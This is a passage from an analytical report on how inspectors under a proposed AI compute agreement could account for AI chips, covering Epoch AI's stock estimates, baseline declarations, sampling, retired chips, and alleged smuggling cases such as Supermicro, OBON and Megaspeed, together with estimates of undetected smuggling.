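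Epoch AI's H100e also measures only a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that the world's stock grew 2.6-fold by this measure in the year to mid-2026, but 4.6-fold in its estimated capacity to run AI agents, for which memory matters more. Peak speed is a reasonable measure for a limit on training, but for a rule about how many copies of a model someone can run, it would understate the capacity of a missing new chip. Inspectors should therefore keep a separate account for each chip model and convert to H100e only at the end, because otherwise a surplus of old chips could hide a shortage of new ones.

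The table is also out of date, since its figures are from December 2025. If the 2.6-fold annual growth was steady, companies had sold about 32 million H100e by mid-2026. According to Epoch AI, shipments of Google's TPUs added about 2 million in the third quarter alone. If "everyone else" still owns a sixth of the total, their holdings have grown to more than 5 million.

Most of the chips in that entry are probably not deliberately hidden. Epoch AI's *Methodology* attributes much of the entry to dozens of smaller companies that rent out AI chips, some of them in government-backed national projects in countries such as France and Canada. Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100e. The entry would also include smuggled chips, since Epoch AI assumes that smugglers did not get them from the largest owners.

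### How company revenue becomes a chip count

Nvidia doesn't publish regular sales figures for each model, so Epoch AI works backwards from its revenue. It takes the part of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that comes from computing hardware, divides it among chip models using what executives told investors, and then divides each share by an estimated price:

chips sold = revenue from that model ÷ average price per chip

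The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the assumed price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion in sales outside China to the H100 and its successor, the H200. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company sold 4 million of them for $100 billion by October 2025. Epoch's full model gives a similar figure, 4.3 million. For Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, the model gives 2.54 million, compared with Huang's 3 million. At 2.5 H100e per chip, the Blackwell gap alone equals over a million H100e.

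The figures for other designers are less reliable. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's results and the price from production costs and profit margins. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its assumptions about how quickly newer TPUs had replaced older ones, which raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by 5 per cent and of their computing capacity by 36 per cent. In March it cut its estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, after Amazon disclosed how many there were.

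In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice in its ownership data, under Oracle and under "Other", which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e. This was 5 per cent of the total, but all of it fell in the remainder, and adding it back to the table would raise "everyone else" from 3.4 million to 4.4 million. A million H100e could complete twelve year-long training runs at 10^27 FLOP, the highest limit in the proposed agreements. An analyst who treated the remainder as a possible hidden stock would have been investigating a counting error larger than almost any covert project.

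Epoch AI estimates the largest companies' chip holdings mainly as shares of Nvidia's sales, using Nvidia's statements about its customers, analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. If 500,000 chips sold to Microsoft disappeared from its warehouses, the calculation would still count them as Microsoft's. More accurate prices and more careful calculations would not fix this, because a comparison can reveal a loss only if someone measures how many chips can be located separately from how many were sold.

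CoreWeave's entry comes closer to that. The company publishes the power capacity of its data centres and, for one year, also published the number of chips it added. Together these figures give 1,472 watts per chip, including the rest of the equipment. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had about 781,000 H100e in operation at the end of 2025, based on its 850 megawatts of capacity and its likely mix of chips. A rougher check, using the ratio of computing to power at a large data centre in Texas, gives 734,000. The two results differ by 6 per cent, or 47,000 H100e. That is good agreement for a market estimate, but 47,000 H100e could be enough for several year-long training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

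### An owner's name is not an address

The last term in the balance is located chips, and knowing who bought a chip doesn't tell us where it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not cover location. American cloud companies have data centres in many countries, and some of their chips belong partly to outside investors. The company that uses a chip often doesn't own it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e in December 2025 but owned very little of the hardware. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Oracle reportedly buys the chips, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own the site, and OpenAI is the main customer. An agreement would have to specify which of these companies declares the chips, or the chips might be counted several times or not at all.

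Epoch AI runs a separate project that uses permits, company documents and satellite images to look for large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it had found the sites of about 15 per cent of the world total. By the balance's definition, about 17 million H100e were unaccounted for, almost four times the 4.5 million without a named owner. Most of the 17 million are surely in ordinary commercial data centres that nobody has tried to list.

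This weakens one of Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusions. They expect that researchers could trace all but around a million of the 4.5 million, and they treat that remainder as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. But a government could build a hidden cluster from chips that belong to a well-known company, and Epoch AI assigns China's 1.12 million H100e only to Chinese companies collectively. An error like the one in April could also double the remaining million or eliminate it. A million H100e is better understood as the size of the gaps in public data.

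### The balance for one country

An account of a single country's chips also has to include imports and exports. Epoch AI now estimates these flows from customs records, which is feasible because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. China's share is about 18 per cent by number of chips, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

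The Chinese share depends heavily on what the analyst includes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, leaving out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e (range 1.8 to 4.8 million) covers both. About 1 million of these are rented chips in other countries, mostly in Southeast Asia. They affect what Chinese developers can train, but they don't belong in a balance of chips in China, and including them there would count them twice in a world total. The other 1.8 million or so were bought legally, smuggled or made in China. Around 200,000 of those come from Chinese designers other than Huawei, such as Alibaba and Baidu, and a tracker following only the largest firms would miss them.

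A second ChinaTalk article also reached 2.8 million, working from demand. It estimates that Chinese AI services and training need at least 558,000 H100e, then assumes that only 20 per cent of the country's chips are working at any moment. The article gives a range of 10 to 30 per cent for that share, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million, so the match between the two articles is weak confirmation.

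Customs records from the importing and exporting countries may also not match. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Inspectors would have to reconcile such records shipment by shipment before using them in a balance.

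### Starting the account with declarations

An agreement would replace most of these estimates with each party's baseline declaration. Each declaration would need to list the model, serial number, owner, building and condition of every chip held on a fixed date. A national total would be almost useless because inspectors could not check it against individual machines. For example, a Chinese government speech cited by a reader of ChinaTalk's first article put the country's AI computing capacity at 1,590,000 petaflops (10^15 FLOP per second) at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic and half as much if it refers to 8-bit.

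Inspectors would compare the declared list of chips with suppliers' records. The chip designer knows which chips it shipped to which server maker. The server maker knows which chips went into each server and who ordered it, and distributors have invoices for later sales. The final owner normally has an asset list for accounting and repairs. If a serial number appears in the suppliers' records but not in the declaration, inspectors would ask the last recorded buyer about that chip.

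These records will have gaps, because even Nvidia does not know for certain where all its chips go. It says in its filings that its figures for customers who buy through other companies are estimates based on purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. About a fifth of its recent revenue came from customers with headquarters in Taiwan, many of them presumably server makers. Nvidia estimates that 76 per cent of its data-centre revenue from these customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe. Inspectors would need the server makers' own books to trace the remaining chips.

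Inspectors could check a random sample of chips, since they could not look at every chip on the first day. If a share f of the chips is missing, the chance that a sample of n includes at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − f)^n. In a country that bought a million chips and left 10,000 out of its declaration, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including a missing chip. If 1,000 were missing, inspectors would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. If only 80 H100s were missing, enough for a year-long run of 10^24 FLOP, they would need about 37,000.

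Inspectors would have to draw the sample from the suppliers' records and ask the owner to show them each chip. A sample from the owner's declaration would show only whether the declared chips exist, and an owner who was hiding others would make sure that they do. Some chips will be missing for innocent reasons, such as an unrecorded resale, so inspectors would need to follow up on each one before drawing conclusions.

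This method is much weaker for Chinese chips sold within China, because the designer, the server maker and the owner all answer to the same government and could alter their records together. Inspectors would have to reconstruct past production from wafer records, memory purchases and staff interviews. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in North Korea in 1992. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in one operation, but the IAEA's samples indicated several operations. Inspectors therefore knew the declaration was false, but could not tell how much plutonium was missing.

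The opening count must also include chips that are not in use yet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips once suppliers deliver them, which can be months before they run in a data centre. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025 but only 16 million were in operation, assuming a delay of one quarter. The other 4 million were in server factories, in transit, in storage or awaiting installation. Both totals exclude finished chips that Nvidia has not sold, and Epoch AI cites a report of about 700,000 H200s in stock at the start of 2026. A declaration that covered only data centres would omit all these chips, so designers, server makers, shippers and warehouses would have to file their own declarations on the same day.

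### Retired and destroyed chips

Once the opening count is complete, the easiest way to remove a chip from the account is to report it as broken. Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years, but it does not subtract retired chips from its totals. This hardly matters for a market estimate, because sales have grown so fast that old chips are a small part of the stock. At the prices Epoch AI uses, everything Nvidia sold from early 2022 to January 2024 is roughly 1.5 million H100e, or 7 per cent of the total at the end of 2025. But that is enough for almost twenty year-long runs at 10^27 FLOP, and no public record shows how many of those chips still work.

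Owners will soon retire many more chips. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year, about 12 million of the 20.2 million H100e were sold in 2025, and owners would retire them between 2028 and 2031. If they falsely reported 1 per cent of these as scrapped, 120,000 H100e would no longer be counted. An agreement that restricted new chips would give owners a reason to run old ones for longer, so a sudden wave of retirements would be suspicious in itself.

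Old chips remain useful to a covert project, which needs computing power and can tolerate high electricity bills. An A100, the model before the H100, counts as about a third of an H100e. About 250 of them, or 32 standard servers, could do 10^24 FLOP in a year. A cloud company that replaces a few thousand A100s may sell them to a dealer, who breaks up the servers and resells the parts. Each sale makes the chips harder to trace, and the company's own books show only that it no longer has them.

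Warranty returns are another source of error. An owner sends a faulty chip back, the supplier ships a replacement with a new serial number, and a workshop may repair the first chip and sell it again. Unless the owner, supplier and workshop all record the exchange in the same way, the count ends up one chip too high or too low. Even a chip that is beyond repair can contain usable memory, as the trade in HBM removed from decoy processors shows.

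Inspectors could compare failure rates between sites that use the same model of chip in similar ways. If a site with 100,000 chips reports that 9 per cent failed in a year and similar sites report 5 per cent, it has 4,000 extra failures to explain. But a careful cheat would exaggerate less. One extra percentage point would probably look like chance or poor cooling, and it would still free 1,000 chips for covert use, more than ten times the number needed for a year-long run at MIRI's limit.

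MIRI's rule that a chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction would be safer. Owners could store dead chips under seal until there were enough to justify an inspection. Inspectors would match the serial numbers, check that each package still contained its processor and memory, and watch a machine shred the chips. Chips lost to fire, theft or shipping accidents would stay listed as unaccounted for, and the last owner would have to explain what happened to them.

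## Tracing smuggled and diverted chips

When a balance shows that chips are missing, investigators have to follow individual chips, shipments and buyers to find out where they went. Nearly all the public evidence on how well this works comes from cases of Nvidia chips reaching China despite American export controls, and much of it consists of allegations that no court has tested. The smugglers in these cases were mostly traders who had to advertise, borrow and get paid, so they left more traces than a government hiding its own project would.

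### How chips leave their stated route

Diversion usually begins with a sale that looks lawful. A buyer in a country allowed to import AI chips orders servers, promises not to resell them to China, and then ships them there. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes two kinds of buyer. Some are shell companies that buy small lots from resellers. Others are working cloud companies that buy in bulk from server makers and send on part of what they receive. The cloud companies are harder to catch because they can show inspectors real data centres.

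Some false buyers are in the United States. In October 2024 a company called Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips, from Lenovo for $10.8 million. According to The Wire China, Hao Global told Lenovo's compliance team that the chips were for an American user, when the real buyer was in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong. Lenovo relied on Hao Global's word about the end user. A domestic sale needs no export licence, so no official had reason to review it beforehand.

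The largest case to reach court concerns servers made by Supermicro, an American company. The US Department of Justice alleges in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw and two other men arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The company allegedly had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China, including $510 million of servers within a few weeks in spring 2025. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. Bloomberg's sources identified the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok firm, and named Alibaba as one of the final customers, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. Alibaba denies any dealings with OBON and says it has never used banned Nvidia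 chips in its data centres.

Sellers stop some suspicious orders. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes court records alleging that three men ordered 750 servers for $170 million, supposedly for customers in Thailand. One company's compliance checks blocked the purchase, and a later order for 500 servers also failed. But a buyer rejected by one seller can try another. CNAS recommends that exporters notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of owner, which would let officials notice a buyer who keeps trying.

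### Customs records and serial numbers

Some countries' customs records are available for individual shipments, including the sender, recipient, value and a description of the goods. An analyst can search them for chip models and look for companies that import restricted chips and then export similar ones. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) used this method to find six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, on their way to two Chinese companies. In one case, Etron Vietnam sent batches of 8 and 16 A100s to a company in Hong Kong. A trade association's listing linked Etron Vietnam to the website of a Chinese company with almost the same name.

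C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, published a broader search in September. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that travelled through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At $25,000 a chip, that is about 540 chips, roughly a thousandth of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved in 2024 and 2025. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips named in the documents.

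The main weakness of customs records is that smugglers can mislabel their goods. CNAS cites dealers who labelled shipments as tea or toys. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site* reports that in May 2025 a Chinese firm, Shanghai Kezhan, received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia declared as "storage chassis". Kezhan also disclosed that it had 32 servers with H200 chips. If the shipment contained those servers, they cost about $340,000 each, a believable price for a server with eight H200s. This doesn't prove that the servers were in the shipment, but customs officers could search for ordinary-sounding products with very high prices.

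Serial numbers are better evidence, as a discovery in Shanghai showed in November 2026. The company Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a server rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million), and the lender's filing with Chinese regulators included the rack's serial number. According to Bloomberg's investigation, carried by The Straits Times as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, reporters typed the number into a public warranty database, which identified the rack as a GB300 NVL72 made by Gigabyte of Taiwan. The rack contains 72 Blackwell chips, and shipping them to China requires an American licence.

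Gigabyte at first refused to name the buyer. Three days after the story appeared, the company said it had delivered the rack to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025 as a sample unit, with all required permits and a signed agreement against diversion. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) adds that smaller deliveries to the same customer followed. Gigabyte has asked the customer for an explanation.

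At about 2.5 H100e per chip, this one rack holds some 180 H100e, more than twice what a year-long training run of 10^24 FLOP needs. It weighs over 1,500 kg, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had once claimed that such racks were too big to smuggle. Investigators could trace it because lenders record serial numbers to identify the machines they may seize. Kezhan's documents listed no serial numbers for its H200 servers, so nobody could trace them this way. A covert state project would not need to pledge its chips for a loan.

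### What Chinese buyers and sellers publish

Public bodies in China publish notices of what they want to buy and who won the contract. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) used these records to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that universities and research institutes had bought under contracts dated between 1 July 2025 and 15 January 2026. The chips were small items in contracts worth millions of dollars, and the suppliers lacked the usual credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. In an earlier project with the New York Times, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and combined them with trade records, which pointed to a Vietnamese company importing servers from Taiwan that were marked as containing restricted chips.

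Procurement records can also help trace chips sought by China's military. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. Some records presented servers as "domestic" Chinese systems although they contained American chips, so a search for foreign brands would have missed them. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports that these records include 540 requests for specific chip models between 2019 and 2025, nearly half of them for the A100 and A800. These requests can't all be counted as export violations, because a request may not have led to a delivery and the period begins before the United States restricted either chip.

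Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise them openly, and their listings give an idea of what is on the market. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for these chips. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 GPUs for complete servers and 400 for separate cards. This implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Several dealers can advertise the same servers, and dealers can advertise servers they only hope to obtain once somebody orders them.

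Procurement notices and listings show that chips got through, and sometimes who has them. Few include a serial number, so they reveal little about the route. Publication is also voluntary in practice, so Beijing could stop publishing contracts for sensitive buyers at any time, and a secret project would presumably never have published any.

### When inspectors visit

An inspection can reliably show whether a buyer still has its chips only if inspectors check the machines themselves. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers before the manufacturer's audit in August 2025. They allegedly reused some of the dummies for a Commerce Department inspection and moved genuine serial-number labels onto them. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations. The inspectors were relying on the labels. If they had switched on a random sample of servers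 and electronically read the identification number from each chip, they would have detected the dummies immediately.

A visit also proves only where chips are that day. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes a news report about a $120 million order that was big enough to require Nvidia's staff to check the installation in person. Epoch AI still lists the order among chips allegedly diverted to China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* mentions smugglers who took the chips out of servers after an inspection. Unannounced repeat visits and location verification would make this riskier for smugglers. American officials have also reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Trackers can reveal a smuggling route, but only for shipments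 that officials already thought worth watching.

### Comparing imports with installed chips

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the best public example of a balance applied to a single buyer. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, founded it in 2023. Nvidia approved it as a customer within four days, according to IBTimes UK, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

Bloomberg counted at least 136,000 GPUs in Megaspeed's imports up to November 2025. Nvidia, which checked the company's sites, catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000. The calculation is

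136,000 imported − 86,000 catalogued = 50,000 chips not located

or 37 per cent of the imports. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of the missing chips are B200s, which makes them worth about 111,000 H100e. That would be enough for a year-long training run above 10^27 FLOP.

Part of the gap could have an innocent explanation. Some chips may have been in transit, in storage, at a site Nvidia didn't visit, or with a lawful new owner. Worldwide, about a fifth of the AI computing capacity sold by the end of 2025 was not yet in operation. If the same share of Megaspeed's imports was awaiting installation and Nvidia had not catalogued it, that would explain 27,000 chips and leave 23,000 unexplained. But Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, so its backlog of uninstalled chips should have shrunk over the rest of the year. The 50,000-chip gap counts as a measured loss only if the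 records behind the two totals cover the same dates and the same kinds of chip.

Other evidence about Megaspeed is suspicious but not decisive. C4ADS found a network of owners who may have ties to China. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* describes a nearly empty office in Singapore and a small Malaysian storefront with no engineers. It also reports that American inspectors visited a Malaysian site in late 2024 and found that servers that should have been running were still sealed in crates. The Shanghai data centre with the Gigabyte rack has links to Alice Huang, and Shuoyao has confirmed that it provides services to Megaspeed. But Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed sent the hardware there.

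Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and faced no charges as of early December 2026. Nvidia's Huang told members of Congress that his company had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*. In November 2026 Megaspeed announced an audit to account for all its restricted GPUs. The audit will be convincing only if it starts from the suppliers' lists of serial numbers and outsiders choose which machines to switch on.

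Malaysia could not have done this calculation from its own records. The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026) explains that Megaspeed's local subsidiary, Speedmatrix, needs no permit to import AI chips, though it has needed one to export them since July 2025. Officials therefore can't detect chips smuggled out without a permit by comparing import and export permits. In late November, Malaysia's trade minister was still asking Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian customers.

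### Comparing purchases with power

Chips that run need electricity, so a buyer with far more chips than power must be storing them, planning a data centre, or sending them elsewhere. OBON's purchases are a good test. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers into about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. At CoreWeave's 1,472 watts per chip, the power that OBON would have needed is

80,000 chips × 1,472 watts ≈ 118 megawatts

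Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (2026) reports that American officials used a figure of about 100 megawatts and said OBON did not have that much power. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation, so a site that big would have been hard to miss. The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) reports that OBON said in May 2024 it would put Nvidia servers in a small data centre in Bangkok. Even a 10-megawatt site would hold fewer than 7,000 of the chips.

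The result doesn't depend on the exact chip count. If Epoch AI's count were double the true number, OBON would still have needed almost 60 megawatts. The $510 million of servers that prosecutors say went to China within weeks in 2025 would have needed about 24 megawatts on their own.

Nvidia rejects the idea that the mismatch should have alarmed it. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country was "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared", and that a start-up can borrow against its servers to secure data-centre space. This is a fair point about a first order, because a young company may well buy chips before its building is ready, but it is much weaker for a customer that kept buying through 2024 and 2025. AI chips lose value quickly, and few businesses would let $2.5 billion of them sit in boxes. A seller could reasonably have asked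 for a signed lease or a power contract before each new delivery.

By the same calculation, Megaspeed's 50,000 unlocated chips would need about 74 megawatts if they were running. Speedmatrix rents space in other companies' data centres, so the landlords' meter readings could confirm or rule out much of that load. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, which would let officials run both tests on every large buyer.

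A power test won't find small diversions, because 80 H100s need only about 120 kilowatts. A careful cloud company could also pass it by building a data centre for all its chips and installing half of them. To catch this, officials would have to compare the declared chips with the electricity the site actually uses. For big buyers, though, the test is cheap and needs no inspector on site, and in OBON's case it could have raised the question before most of the servers had left.

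Officials can also apply the test to a whole region. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, told Bloomberg he had never received a clear answer on how Southeast Asia could use so many chips without serving Chinese customers. But Chinese companies can legally rent many of those chips, so officials can't tell from high imports alone how many have moved to China.

### Estimating the smuggling that nobody detected

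Known smuggling cases account for only some of the chips smuggled. In April 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate of all the AI chips smuggled into China up to the end of 2025, including undetected ones. It combined two estimates, one based on chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other on chips for sale in China.

The estimate based on diversion starts with a list of public cases, excluding failed attempts. These cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents.

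| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supermicro servers | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| A broker known as Mike | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Seven smaller cases | about 8,000 | about 8,000 |

The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost nine-tenths of the H100e, and neither is proven. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips, reached China. The midpoints of those ranges, plus the smaller cases, give about 190,000 H100e. Epoch AI then subtracts around a fifth for false or exaggerated reports, which leaves a little over 150,000.

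The next step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that comes to light:

total smuggled = amount detected ÷ detection rate

Nobody has measured this rate. Epoch AI chose a median of 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It gives the likely range as 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. The choice of rate has the following effect on a starting figure of 150,000 H100e.

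| Assumed detection rate | Implied total, H100e |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 50% | 300,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's simulation draws thousands of random values from each range instead of using the middle value. Its median for this half of the model is 530,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. This interval almost exactly matches the spread in the table, so its width comes mainly from not knowing the detection rate.

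Dividing by 25 per cent also multiplies every uncertain allegation by four. On the simple arithmetic above, the total is about 435,000 H100e if none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China and 790,000 if all of them did. Using a single detection rate for all cases is also questionable, because investigators are more likely to notice a scheme with 50,000 chips than one with 50. If they had found all the very large schemes and a quarter of the small ones, the total would be only about 225,000, below the bottom of Epoch AI's final range. But they probably had not found all the very large ones. Since April, American prosecutors have charged a man over servers with $300 million worth of chips, and Singapore has charged an executive over 917 servers. Unless those cases overlap with the ones on the list, the list was missing some large schemes.

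The estimate from resale is separate:

chips smuggled = number of dealers × chips per dealer per year ÷ share of smuggled chips that pass through dealers

Epoch AI estimates that 38 to 150 dealers each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips in 2024. It relies on reporting by newspapers such as the *Wall Street Journal*, which counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers, which raises the total to around 146,000. For part of 2025, it allows for much bigger dealers because the *Financial Times* reported that one had sold almost $400 million of chips while the United States was blocking sales of the H20. Over both years, the median for this half of the model is 700,000 H100e, with an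 interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This would be about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's. The lower end of the combined interval is higher than that of either estimate because Epoch AI treats the two as independent, so averaging them cancels some of their errors. But they are not fully independent, since some of the same cases inform both, and Epoch AI acknowledges it can't tell how many of the chips seen on the market came from the Supermicro scheme. The combined interval should therefore be wider. Epoch AI's statement that the total is "almost certain" to exceed 300,000 is also too strong, since its own diversion estimate allows for 180,000.

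CNAS and ChinaTalk had made earlier estimates, which are lower but well within Epoch AI's range.

| Estimate | 2024, H100e | 2025, H100e | Total, with 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 103,000 | not covered | not covered |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

These three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS's estimate of about 140,000 chips and counted each chip as one H100e. Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS model puts the total at only 103,000 H100e because many of the chips were A100s. Epoch AI also used CNAS's 2024 range for the number of dealers and took most of its range for their sales from CNAS. For 2025, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both relied on the Supermicro case and the *Financial Times* report, and their estimates differ mostly because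 Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were Blackwells. News of the Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

Engadget reports that American officials now think China has smuggled in more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. All of these estimates are consistent with that figure, so it does little to help choose between them.

Investigators could use serial numbers to measure the detection rate instead of guessing it. They would collect the serial numbers of a few hundred chips on the Chinese market, chosen as randomly as possible, and compare them with those in known diversion cases. If a quarter matched, the detection rate would be about 25 per cent. Dealers who show their stock to customers might reveal enough serial numbers to begin.

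It is also unclear how useful the smuggled chips are. Nvidia says it gives no service or support for diverted systems, and ChinaTalk doubts how well large clusters would run without it. A covert project would also lack this support, but one that needed only 80 H100e could buy several times as many and use the extras for spare parts.

### Investigations, seizures and budgets

The detection rate depends partly on how many investigators there are. In June 2025 CNAS calculated that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while BIS had $55 million a year for enforcement. According to Gerut, Congress has since added $44 million, and the administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal year 2027, which would double the export control workforce. BIS also plans to station officers in Taiwan and Finland.

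Penalties have increased too, but they are a poor measure of success against chip smuggling. Of the nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures that BIS announced in the year to May 2026, $252 million came from Applied Materials, which had shipped chipmaking equipment rather than AI chips. By November, the government had charged 17 people in six semiconductor smuggling investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

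Investigations are slow compared with the working life of a chip. The Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected the company with the Singaporean authorities that June. The United States did not put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist until November 2026. If the missing chips did go to China, their users may have had them for two years by then, long enough for a complete training run.

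Authorities seize far fewer chips than smugglers are estimated to move. Taiwan's Coast Guard seized 56 servers in May 2026 from a network that had allegedly already sent 74 to China, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*. At eight chips each, the seized servers held about 450 chips, whereas Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 280,000 in 2025. Prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager whom they call the network's "core figure". Nvidia disputes this and says it found no sign that he knew about the scheme. In a Florida case, American authorities stopped a shipment of 50 H200s, but 400 A100s had already been shipped.

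Most of the action in late 2026 was arrests, charges and new rules, which came after the chips had left. American authorities arrested Greg Lui on 1 October over the $300 million of chips mentioned above. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Singapore brought a charge over the 917 servers, which may contain Nvidia chips. Malaysia opened its investigation of Speedmatrix in the same week. The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, and officials say they don't regard the company as a target.

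Since November, BIS has required licences for five more countries, which should make diversion through Southeast Asia harder. But companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report on their chips, according to The Vanguard USA. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to four of the five countries. Smugglers will probably look for other countries to route chips through, as they did after earlier restrictions, so analysts should watch for sudden growth in server imports elsewhere.

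None of this recovers the chips already in China. Some may be hidden only from the United States, since Chinese lenders accepted restricted servers as collateral and filed the details with regulators. Beijing could declare such chips under an international agreement. But the suppliers' records would list them in Malaysia or Thailand, and declaring them would reveal who had smuggled them. Owners who feared prosecution or seizure would have reason to stay silent. An agreement should therefore promise not to punish owners who declare smuggled chips by a fixed date. Otherwise, several hundred thousand H100e could still be hidden when the agreement begins.

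## Registering chips and checking where they are

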